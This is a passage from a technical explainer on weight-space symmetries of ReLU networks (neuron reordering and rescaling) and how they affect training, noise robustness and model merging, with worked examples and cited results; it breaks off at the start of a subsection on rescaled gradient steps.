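# Weight-space symmetries in neural networks: how reordering neurons and rescaling layers affect training, noise robustness and measures of simplicity

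## How different weights can compute the same function

A weight-space symmetry of a neural network is a change to its weights that leaves the function it computes unchanged. Networks of ReLU neurons, a widely used kind, have two such symmetries at every setting of their weights. One reorders the neurons within a layer, and the other multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. Training and random noise in the weights affect a reordered network just as they affect the original, but they affect a rescaled one differently. Anyone judging how simple a network is from its weights has to account for that difference.

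### Networks, weights and training

A feedforward network passes its input, a list of numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds one more number (the bias), and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the total. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the activation

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z),$$

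which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with a negative total is inactive on that input. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the output layer usually just takes weighted sums with no activation. A network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons therefore computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)+d,$$

where $w_i$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$, $b_i$ is its bias, $a_i$ holds its outgoing weights and $d$ is the output bias. In matrix form this is $f(x)=A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)+d$, with one row of $W$ and one column of $A$ per hidden neuron. A deeper network feeds the outputs of one hidden layer into the next.

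Biases count as weights from here on. A full list of a network's weights is one point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. For example, in *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons each on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. With 784 inputs, 10 outputs and a bias on every neuron, such a network is a point in a space of 19,184,010 dimensions.

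Training searches that space. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are on average over the training examples:

$$L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_k),y_k\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights, $y_k$ is the right answer for input $x_k$, and $\ell$ scores a single output. Gradient descent computes the gradient $\nabla L$, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, with $\eta$ the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD). Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from weights that earlier training has already produced, usually on new data.

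The map from weight settings to functions is many-to-one. Two weight settings are functionally equivalent when they give the same output on every input. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) also applies the term to networks of different shapes, such as a large network and a pruned copy that computes the same function, but reordering neurons and rescaling layers keep the shape fixed. The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, so equivalent settings have equal loss on any data. Their gradients can differ, because a gradient also depends on the loss at neighbouring weight settings.

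### Reordering neurons

Permuting a hidden layer means reordering its neurons, moving each neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together. This leaves $f$ unchanged because its formula is a sum over neurons, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

The matrix version is useful for deeper networks. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which shuffles the entries of a vector. The ReLU acts on each entry separately, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(Pz)=P\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and undoing the shuffle afterwards gives

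$$AP^{\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(PWx+Pb)=AP^{\top}P\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)=A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b).$$

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged for any activation, not just ReLU, provided every neuron in the layer uses the same one. A weight matrix between two hidden layers can be permuted on both sides, once to match the neuron order in the layer before it and once to match the order in the layer after it.

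Many modern networks have residual connections, which add the output of one layer directly to the output of a later one. Reordering neurons can still leave the function of such a network unchanged, but the neurons on both sides of the addition must be reordered in the same way. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) presents a program that works out these constraints from a network's code. In ResNet-18, an image classifier with 20 convolutional layers, it finds twelve groups of neurons that can be reordered independently of one another.

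### Rescaling neurons and layers

Rescaling does depend on the ReLU, through a property with the name positive homogeneity. For any $c>0$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

Multiplying by a positive number never changes the sign of $z$, so it never switches the neuron on or off. It only stretches the output. (A negative $c$ breaks this: $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1)=0$, whereas $-\mathrm{ReLU}(1)=-1$.) Now multiply one neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$:

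$$\frac{a_i}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w_i\cdot x+c\,b_i)=\frac{a_i}{c}\,c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)=a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

If you multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant, the two changes cancel and the network computes the same function. Neyshabur and his co-authors call two networks rescaling equivalent when a sequence of such steps turns one into the other.

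A small deep network shows both symmetries at work. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, use

$$f(x)=-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+1\big).$$

Swapping the two first-layer neurons changes the order of terms in the inner sums. Halving the incoming weight of the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ turns it into $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and doubling its outgoing weight restores its original contribution, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. At $x=3$, the original, swapped and rescaled networks all output $-6+1=-5$.

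Each hidden neuron in a network can be rescaled by its own factor. In *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), if neuron $v$ has factor $\lambda_v$, the weight from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$ is multiplied by $\lambda_v/\lambda_u$ and the bias of $v$ by $\lambda_v$. Inputs and outputs keep the factor 1, because no weights beyond them could compensate for a change. The ratios along any path from an input to an output therefore multiply to 1.

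Rescaling a whole layer is the special case in which all its neurons share one factor, for example when the layer's weight matrix and biases are multiplied by 10 and the next weight matrix is divided by 10. The MNIST network above has 8,000 independent neuron factors but only two layer factors. Layer rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the neurons in a layer, whereas neuron rescaling can make a single neuron out of 4,000 much larger. This distinction matters later because a quantity may be unchanged by one kind of rescaling but not the other.

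The available symmetries depend on the activation. Suppose an invertible matrix $M$ satisfies $\sigma(Mz)=M\sigma(z)$ for an activation $\sigma$. Then replacing $(W,b,A)$ by $(MW,Mb,AM^{-1})$ leaves the function unchanged, by the same cancellation as before. For the ReLU, the matrices that qualify are the permutations, the diagonal matrices with positive entries, and products of the two, so the condition covers both reordering and rescaling. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists related cases. With no activation, every invertible matrix works. With tanh, an S-shaped activation for which $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, flipping the sign of all of a neuron's weights preserves the function, but rescaling them does not.

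### Orbits, and a network with one neuron

The orbit of a weight setting under a family of symmetries is the set of all settings those symmetries can turn it into. Permutation and rescaling produce orbits with quite different shapes.

A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ orderings, so its permutation orbit is a set of $n!$ isolated points, or fewer if two neurons are exact copies, since swapping those changes nothing. Ten ReLU neurons have 3,628,800 orderings. Reed and Marks (1999), in their textbook *Neural Smithing*, count 3.7 billion equivalent settings for ten tanh neurons, including sign flips. For a layer of 4,000 neurons, $n!$ has more than 12,000 digits. All these copies are the same distance from the origin of weight space, because reordering weights or flipping their signs does not change their magnitudes. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network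 Error Surfaces*, accordingly found that the copies of an optimal setting lie on one sphere.

Rescaling factors vary continuously, so a rescaling orbit is a curve or a surface. The smallest case fits on a sheet of paper. Take one input, one hidden neuron, one output and no biases:

$$f(x)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx).$$

The one-neuron network $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ when $(w,a)=(1,1)$, when $(w,a)=(10,\,0.1)$, and more generally when $(w,a)=(c,\,1/c)$ for any $c>0$. For positive $w$ the network equals $wa\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so its output depends on the weights only through their product. The equivalent settings form the positive branch of the hyperbola $wa=1$, which extends to infinity in both directions, so they can differ greatly in size. The squared length of $(w,a)$ is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,\,0.1)$. Permutation gives no other equivalent settings here because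 there is only one neuron.

With $n$ neurons, each with its own factor, the rescaling orbit is in general an $n$-dimensional surface, and permutation makes up to $n!$ copies of it. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that, for every ReLU architecture with at least two neurons in the input layer and in each hidden layer, the number of independent directions in which small weight changes can change the function is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. This is because rescaling removes one dimension per hidden neuron, while permutation removes none because it is discrete. For the MNIST network, rescaling removes 8,000 dimensions out of 19 million. That is a tiny share, but rescaling along just one of these dimensions can move the weights arbitrarily far without changing the function.

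### Whether there are other symmetries

Robert Hecht-Nielsen described permutation symmetry in 1990 and asked whether reordering neurons and flipping signs account for every case in which two networks of the same shape compute the same function. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann showed that they do for tanh networks with one hidden layer, provided no neuron is redundant. Rescaling drew attention later, with the ReLU. In 2015, Neyshabur and his co-authors pointed out that ordinary gradient descent behaves differently on networks that are equivalent under rescaling, and they designed a training method that behaves the same on all of them.

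For ReLU networks, Hecht-Nielsen's question has a more complicated answer. Permutation and rescaling preserve the function at every point of weight space, but some points also have hidden symmetries, meaning equivalent settings that neither operation can reach. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the full list for networks with one hidden layer. Most of these are unsurprising. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can be anything. If its incoming weights are all zero, it outputs a constant, which the output bias can absorb. If two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so that sum can be split between them in any proportion.

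Beyond these there is exactly one more class, and it comes from the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$. Reversing the sign of everything that enters a neuron changes the neuron's output by a linear function of the input. If several neurons reverse at once and their linear changes add up to a constant, the output bias can mop up the rest. Ramakrishnan's example has two inputs and three neurons:

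$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-1)-6$$

equals

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2+2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1)-10$$

for every input. At $(0,0)$, for instance, the first is $0+0+0-6$ and the second is $2+1+1-10$. The trick works because the three incoming weight vectors, $(1,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, sum to zero.

Coincidences like that are rare. Ramakrishnan proves that the settings with no symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling are dense. The proof also implies that the exceptions all satisfy some polynomial equation, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability 1. For one hidden layer, then, permutation and rescaling are the only symmetries except at special weights. The exceptions still matter because a trained network can be very close to one, with two neurons that are almost duplicates.

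*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes several ways that depth creates hidden symmetries. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives only non-negative inputs, because they are the outputs of ReLUs. If its weights and bias are all negative, it never activates, and small changes to those weights don't affect the network's output. Two neurons in adjacent layers may also never be active on the same input, in which case small changes to the weight between them have no effect. Neither situation requires the weights to take exact values, so each occurs throughout a region of weight space with positive volume. The paper's experiments on randomly initialized networks suggest that the probability of having no hidden symmetries falls toward 0 as networks get deeper and rises toward 1 as the input and the layers get wider together.

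Grigsby and colleagues also proved that networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input have some settings free of hidden symmetries. Ramakrishnan's three-neuron network is a counterexample to a lemma in their proof, but the conclusion still looks safe because Grillo and Montúfar obtain an open region of such settings for every architecture their dimension count covers. They also find regions where hidden symmetries persist even though no neuron can be removed. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) constructs networks in which every pair of consecutive layers, taken alone, has only the two standard symmetries, while the whole network has more.

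## Why reordering neurons changes nothing in training, noise tolerance or fine-tuning

Training and noise tolerance both depend on the loss at nearby weights. Reordering neurons is a symmetry that, unlike rescaling, preserves lengths and angles in weight space, so it doesn't affect either one.

### The orthogonality test

Reordering and rescaling are both linear: each multiplies the list of weights $\theta$ by an invertible matrix $g$. Because $g$ leaves the function unchanged, $L(g\theta)=L(\theta)$ at every $\theta$. Differentiating both sides with the chain rule gives $g^{\top}\nabla L(g\theta)=\nabla L(\theta)$, and so

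$$\nabla L(g\theta)=g^{-\top}\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $g^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $g$. A second differentiation gives the rule for the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the loss curves:

$$H(g\theta)=g^{-\top}H(\theta)\,g^{-1}.$$

These derivatives do not exist at the kinks of a ReLU network, but $g$ maps kinks to kinks, and the two rules hold everywhere else. In *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) derive rules of the same form for a larger family of symmetries, including ones that add neurons to a network.

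Now take one step of gradient descent. Transforming the weights first and then stepping leads to

$$g\theta-\eta\,g^{-\top}\nabla L(\theta),$$

whereas stepping first and then transforming leads to

$$g\theta-\eta\,g\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

The two results agree for every possible gradient exactly when $g^{-\top}=g$, or equivalently $g^{\top}g=I$. These matrices are called orthogonal, and they rotate or reflect a space without changing any length or angle. Gradient descent is therefore equivariant under any orthogonal symmetry, meaning that transforming the weights and then training gives the same result as training and then transforming. *Universal approximation and model compression for radial neural networks* (2021) proves this for any learning rate and any number of steps. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) proves a version for any orthogonal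 change of coordinates, whether or not it is a symmetry of the loss. Orthogonality matters because the gradient points where the loss rises fastest per unit of distance, and only orthogonal linear maps preserve every distance in weight space.

The symmetries of deep linear networks include every invertible matrix at a hidden layer. According to *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), the orthogonal matrices leave the dynamics of gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) unchanged, but the others generally do not.

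The same condition covers curvature, size and noise. For an orthogonal $g$ the Hessian rule becomes $H(g\theta)=g\,H(\theta)\,g^{-1}$, and a matrix keeps its eigenvalues under that operation, so both copies sit in equally sharp or flat places. The length of the weight vector (the L2 norm) stays the same by definition. For noise, let $\varepsilon$ be a list of independent Gaussian random numbers with equal variance, one per weight. Such a list has the same distribution after any rotation or reflection, so $\varepsilon$ and $g\varepsilon$ are statistically interchangeable, and

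$$L(g\theta+\varepsilon)\;\sim\;L(g\theta+g\varepsilon)=L\big(g(\theta+\varepsilon)\big)=L(\theta+\varepsilon),$$

where $\sim$ means "has the same distribution as". The average damage from noise is therefore the same for both copies, and so is the chance of any particular amount of damage.

Every permutation matrix $g$ satisfies $g^{\top}g=I$. It only rearranges the weights, so each row and column holds a single 1 among zeros, and the transpose puts the weights back. Rescaling generally doesn't satisfy this condition. In the one-neuron network $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, rescaling by $c$ is the matrix $g=\mathrm{diag}(c,1/c)$, and $g^{\top}g=\mathrm{diag}(c^2,1/c^2)$ is the identity only when $c=1$. The incoming weight is multiplied by $c$ while its gradient is divided by $c$, so rescaled copies generally train differently.

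The noise argument needed Gaussian noise because a general rotation mixes the weights together. A permutation only moves weights around, so it also gives equal results for any noise drawn independently from one distribution, for noise proportional to each weight's size, for rounding every weight to fewer digits, and for deleting the smallest weights.

### One training step by hand

Take a network with two hidden neurons, no biases and one input, $f(x)=a_1\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)+a_2\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$. Let the neurons $(w,a)$ be $(1,2)$ and $(3,-1)$. At $x=1$ the output is $2-3=-1$. If the right answer is 0 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.5. The gradient for each incoming weight is the error times the neuron's outgoing weight, and the gradient for each outgoing weight is the error times the neuron's activation. With a step size of 0.1, one step does this:

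| Neuron before | Gradient | Neuron after |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,2)$ | $(-2,\,-1)$ | $(1.2,\,2.1)$ |
| $(3,\,-1)$ | $(1,\,-3)$ | $(2.9,\,-0.7)$ |

The new output is $1.2\times2.1-2.9\times0.7=2.52-2.03=0.49$. Listing the neurons in the other order swaps the rows of the table without changing any numbers, so the reordered copy also outputs 0.49.

Reordering also leaves noise tolerance unchanged. The diagonal entries of the Hessian at the starting weights add up to 15 in either order, so independent noise of small variance $\sigma^2$ on each weight raises the expected loss by about $7.5\,\sigma^2$ for both copies.

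### From one step to a whole training run

Let $P$ be the matrix that applies a permutation to the full list of weights. Train one network from $\theta_0$ and a copy from $\theta'_0=P\theta_0$, with the same batches of examples in the same order. Suppose that after $t$ steps $\theta'_t=P\theta_t$. The two networks compute the same function, so they have the same loss $L_t$ on the next batch, and because $P$ is orthogonal, $\nabla L_t(P\theta_t)=P\,\nabla L_t(\theta_t)$. Then

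$$\theta'_{t+1}=P\theta_t-\eta P\nabla L_t(\theta_t)=P\theta_{t+1}.$$

The relation holds at step 0, so it holds at every step. The two networks therefore give identical outputs throughout training and have identical loss curves and test accuracy.

The same induction covers fine-tuning on new data, because the starting weights $\theta_T$ and $P\theta_T$ still differ only by $P$. This holds even if some layers are frozen or each layer has its own learning rate, since reordering never moves a weight from one layer to another.

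The proof extends to most of what practical training adds to plain gradient descent. Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, $m\leftarrow\beta m+\nabla L$. If the two networks' gradients and old sums differ only by the permutation $P$, so do their new sums. Weight decay subtracts a small multiple of the weights, and that multiple is permuted too. Gradient clipping shrinks gradients that are too long, and a permutation does not change their length.

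Adam, the standard optimizer for large models, also keeps a running average $v$ of each weight's squared gradient and moves the weight by $\eta\,m/(\sqrt v+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and $m$ is now a running average. It squares, takes roots and divides separately for each weight. These operations commute with permutation, as ReLU does, so Adam is equivariant under permutation. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) uses the closely related fact that a fully connected network starting from independent random weights learns equally well if its input coordinates are shuffled, whether it is trained with Adam or gradient descent.

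Adam, however, is not equivariant under general rotations, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose their first gradient is $(1,0)$. On its first step, Adam in effect divides each entry by its absolute value, so it moves the weights by $-\eta(1,0)$. If we rotate weight space by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes $(0.71,0.71)$ and Adam moves the weights by $-\eta(1,1)$. Equivariance would require the rotated version of the original step, $-\eta(0.71,0.71)$.

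This failure matters in practice because some architectures have rotation symmetries. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out that rotating the internal representation of a transformer (the architecture behind language models) and adjusting the surrounding weights gives a network with the same outputs. Gradient descent trains the two networks identically, but Adam does not. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) makes the same distinction between permutations and rotations for optimizers that use squared gradients. An optimizer can avoid this problem by replacing the whole momentum matrix $M=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ with $UV^{\top}$, because rotating the rows or columns of $M$ then rotates the result in the same way. All of these optimizers train a network identically after its neurons are reordered.

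### What breaks the exact match

The proof assumes that nothing in the training procedure depends on a neuron's position in its layer, and real training code often violates this assumption in small ways.

When two copies of a network that differ only in neuron order diverge in training, the cause is usually random numbers. Dropout, for example, switches off random neurons at each step. With the same random seed, it switches off position 5 in both copies, but position 5 holds a different neuron in each. A new output layer for fine-tuning causes the same problem, because its random starting weights are assigned by position. Still, if the random numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution at every position, both copies have the same probability of any given outcome, so their averages over many runs agree.

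Rounding has a similar effect. Computers add numbers with finite precision, so the order of addition can change the last digit of a sum. For example, in standard double precision, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ and $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Reordering neurons changes the order of addition, and a long training run can amplify the discrepancy. The same discrepancy arises between two runs of one unpermuted network on hardware that varies the order of addition, so it is not specific to permutation.

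Fixed differences between positions are more serious because averaging does not remove them. If someone gives neuron 5 its own learning rate or permanently deletes some of its incoming weights, moving another neuron into position 5 changes how that neuron trains. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases in layers with weight matrix $F+D\odot W$, where $W$ holds the trainable weights, $F$ and $D$ are fixed matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Sparse networks fit this form, with $D$ made up of zeros and ones.

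Even then the symmetry can survive approximately. Real inputs rarely vary in every possible direction, so a neuron without access to one pixel can often recover that pixel's value from neighbouring ones. If so, each neuron in the layer can compute every function the others can on the inputs that actually occur, though the weights required differ in size. Bürgin and colleagues argue that position matters in practice when this difference is large, since training tends to favour small weights. A network with no exact permutation symmetry may thus still have many nearly equivalent weight settings.

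### Identical neurons stay identical

Permutation does shape training at the weight settings that it leaves in place. Suppose two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights, the same bias and the same outgoing weights. Let $S$ be the matrix that swaps them. Swapping identical neurons changes nothing, so $S\theta=\theta$, and the gradient rule gives

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\nabla L(S\theta)=S\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

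Two identical neurons get the same gradient, so each training step changes them equally and they stay identical whatever the data, batch size or learning rate. Training starts from random weights because a layer whose neurons all started equal would keep behaving like a layer with one neuron.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, call such a region an invariant set because gradient descent cannot leave it after entering. Each pair of neurons in the same hidden layer has one, so the MNIST network with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons has 15,996,000. A narrower network could replace any network in these sets.

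The argument depends on the swap being orthogonal. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Zhao, Luo and Zhang, 2025) gives a counterexample for a map that is not orthogonal. The model $(\theta_1-\theta_2)x$ is unchanged when $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ becomes $(\theta_1+\theta_2,\,2\theta_2)$, and this map fixes exactly the points with $\theta_2=0$. But the gradient of the output is $(x,-x)$, so training immediately moves $\theta_2$ away from 0. For networks with one hidden layer and a generic smooth activation, the paper also proves that symmetries account for all the sets that trap gradient flow regardless of data and loss. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which has a kink.

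Invariant sets also produce saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. Swapping two neurons reflects weight space across the set where their weights are equal. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives that, at any point on this set, the gradient has no component pointing off the set, and the Hessian splits into one block for directions within the set and another for directions off it. A point with the lowest loss within the set therefore has zero gradient in the full weight space too. If the second block has a negative eigenvalue there, the point is a saddle, and the loss falls as the two neurons' weights move apart along the corresponding eigenvector.

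Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, found these points between permuted copies of a minimum. They constructed smooth paths along which the weights of two neurons meet and then trade places. Where the neurons coincide, the gradient is zero, and at least as many Hessian eigenvalues vanish as there are neurons in the next layer. These flat directions come from the hidden symmetry of duplicate neurons: for each neuron in the next layer, outgoing weight can shift from one duplicate to the other without changing the network's output. In a small function-fitting network and in a deeper network on MNIST, some of the meeting points were first-order saddles, which have a single downhill direction.

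A randomly initialized network starts outside every invariant set, and gradient flow cannot carry it onto one in finite time, but the noise of stochastic gradient descent can pull it close. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the one-dimensional loss $\tfrac14(\theta^2-\mu)^2$, where $\theta$ can be read as the difference between two neurons, so that swapping them flips its sign. The loss has two equally good minima at $\pm\sqrt\mu$, which are permuted copies of each other, and a peak at $\theta=0$, where the neurons are identical. Without noise, training moves away from the peak. If the random part of each step is proportional to $\theta$, with strength $\zeta$, the noise vanishes at the peak, and once $\zeta^2>2\mu$ training converges to the peak. In general, invariant points become attractive when the noise grows fast enough around them to outweigh the downward curvature, and a higher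 learning rate makes the noise stronger.

The experiments support this in larger networks. Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 (the same format, a hundred classes). They replaced ReLU with a smooth activation so that rescaling would not confuse the comparison. Some layers ended with large clusters of neurons that had nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights as one another, and higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons. Networks trained longer at a high learning rate before it was lowered also had fewer distinct neurons and better test accuracy. This is a correlation, and the paper proves that collapse helps generalization only for two-layer linear networks. Changing the batch size did not have such a clear effect.

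### Matching neurons before averaging networks

Averaging two permuted copies of a network can produce a much worse network, even though the copies behave identically. The two orderings of the example network are $\{(1,2),(3,-1)\}$ and $\{(3,-1),(1,2)\}$. Averaging them position by position gives two neurons at $(2,0.5)$, which together output 2 at $x=1$, where both copies output $-1$. The loss is 0.5 at either end of the straight line between the copies and 2 in the middle. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss along such a line exceeds the linear interpolation of the endpoint losses, which here is 1.5.

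Initialization gives no position a special role and training is equivariant to reordering, so independent runs end up with their neurons in different orders, as Bürgin and colleagues note. Neurons in the same position in two separately trained networks therefore have no particular relation to each other. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that these differences in order account for most of the loss barrier between runs. *Model Merging* (2026) states the conjecture as the claim that most solutions can be permuted so that no barrier remains on the straight lines between them.

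Neuron matching tries to find the right permutation. The simplest version, weight matching, reorders the neurons of network B to make its weights as close as possible to those of network A:

$$\min_{P}\;\lVert\theta_A-P\theta_B\rVert^2.$$

For a single hidden layer, this is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and standard algorithms solve it quickly. In the example, the total mismatch is $13+13=26$ if the neurons are paired as listed and 0 if they are swapped, so the algorithm swaps them and the average is the original network. In deep networks, each weight matrix depends on the orderings of two layers, so the usual method updates one layer at a time until no update improves the match. Other methods match neurons by their activations on data, or search directly for the permutation that minimizes the loss of the averaged network.

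*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) found that a single permutation can align two whole training runs, so that each pair of partly trained networks along the way has a low barrier between them. The induction above guarantees this for exact permuted copies, but these runs had different starting weights, so the finding is a regularity of training that the symmetry alone does not imply.

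How well matching works depends heavily on width. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, matched pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers and found that barriers stayed large at the standard width and at twice that width. At 16 times the standard width, mixing in 10% of the matched partner's weights raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. The same mix with an unmatched partner lowered it by 0.07 points, and a move of the same size in a random direction had no effect. The gain is tiny, but it shows that matching finds an informative direction in weight space.

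Width alone can also remove the barrier. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged very wide networks without any matching. Averaging two VGG-11 classifiers on CIFAR-10, at 16 times the normal width, lost 1.3 points of accuracy, and averaging two ResNet-20 networks at 32 times the normal width lost 2.7. With weight matching, accuracy fell more, by 7.0 and 5.1 points, though with standard deviations of around 3 points. Even random reorderings did little harm. The researchers had to multiply the averaged network's outputs by a constant to make the loss match as well, but this does not change the network's answers.

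The explanation is that two networks can share one set of weights without interfering. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the activations of the two networks in some layer and $W_A$ and $W_B$ their weights into the next. If $W_A a_B=0$ and $W_B a_A=0$, then

$$\frac{W_A+W_B}{2}\cdot\frac{a_A+a_B}{2}=\frac{W_Aa_A+W_Ba_B}{4}.$$

The averaged layer carries out both networks' computations side by side at reduced scale, and the final output points in the same direction as the sum of the two networks' outputs. A low barrier is therefore not evidence that two networks are the same up to reordering, because their computations may simply not interfere with each other.

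Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, turned this into a matching method. It looks for a permutation that makes the interference terms $W_Aa_B$ and $W_Ba_A$ as small as possible, rather than one that makes the two networks similar. One variant estimates these terms from the weights alone, and another uses activations on data. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three pairs of networks. Fashion-MNIST consists of small images of clothing, and "×16" means 16 times the standard width.

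| Networks and data | Originals | Plain average | Weight matching | Least interference, weights only | Least interference, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9 | 72.5 | 82.9 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| VGG-11 (×1), CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20 (×16), CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 89.5 | 92.0 |
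| VGG-11 (×2), CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-20 (×32), CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 | 73.2 |

Weight matching beat the plain average in every row but the last, where it made no difference, and the new method beat weight matching everywhere except on MNIST. The gap was larger for networks trained on different data. Ito and colleagues trained two ResNet-20 networks on different halves of the CIFAR-10 classes, reordered one and added their weights. The combined network reached 83.3% accuracy on all ten classes, against 79.5% for averaging the outputs of the two originals. Weight matching did worse than no matching in these tests. This makes sense because networks that learned different things have few neurons in common to match.

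Permutation matching can also fail on architectures with more symmetries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports that barriers between transformers often remain after permutation matching. In ReLU networks, it does not account for rescaling. For example, the one-neuron networks $(w,a)=(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, but their average, $(5.5,0.55)$, computes $3.025\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Reordering cannot help with a single neuron, but rescaling the second network to $(1,1)$ before averaging removes the error.

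*Scale-Equivariant Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, splits the barrier into a part due to neuron order and a part due to mismatched neuron scales. It proves a lower bound on the scale part that depends on how much the two networks' neuron scales differ. Its algorithm alternates between choosing a permutation and choosing a scale for each neuron. On ResNets for CIFAR-10, it reduced the barrier left after permutation matching by 74%.

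## How rescaling changes gradients and the next training steps

Unlike reordering, rescaling is not an orthogonal transformation of the weights, so a rescaled copy of a network trains differently even though it starts with the same outputs. Training the copy with one learning rate is exactly equivalent to training the original with a separate learning rate for every weight.

### A learning rate for every weight

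A rescaling multiplies each weight $\theta_i$ by some positive factor $d_i$. The matrix $g$ is therefore diagonal, and the general gradient rule reduces to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}(g\theta)=\frac{1}{d_i}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta).$$

Rescaling a weight by $d$ divides its gradient by $d$. Adding 0.01 to a weight that has been made ten times larger changes the function as much as adding 0.001 to the original, so the loss is ten times less sensitive to changes in the larger weight. Wang (2026) proves this rule in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* for ReLU networks of any depth and any differentiable loss that depends on the weights only through the outputs.

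Now take a gradient step on the rescaled network:

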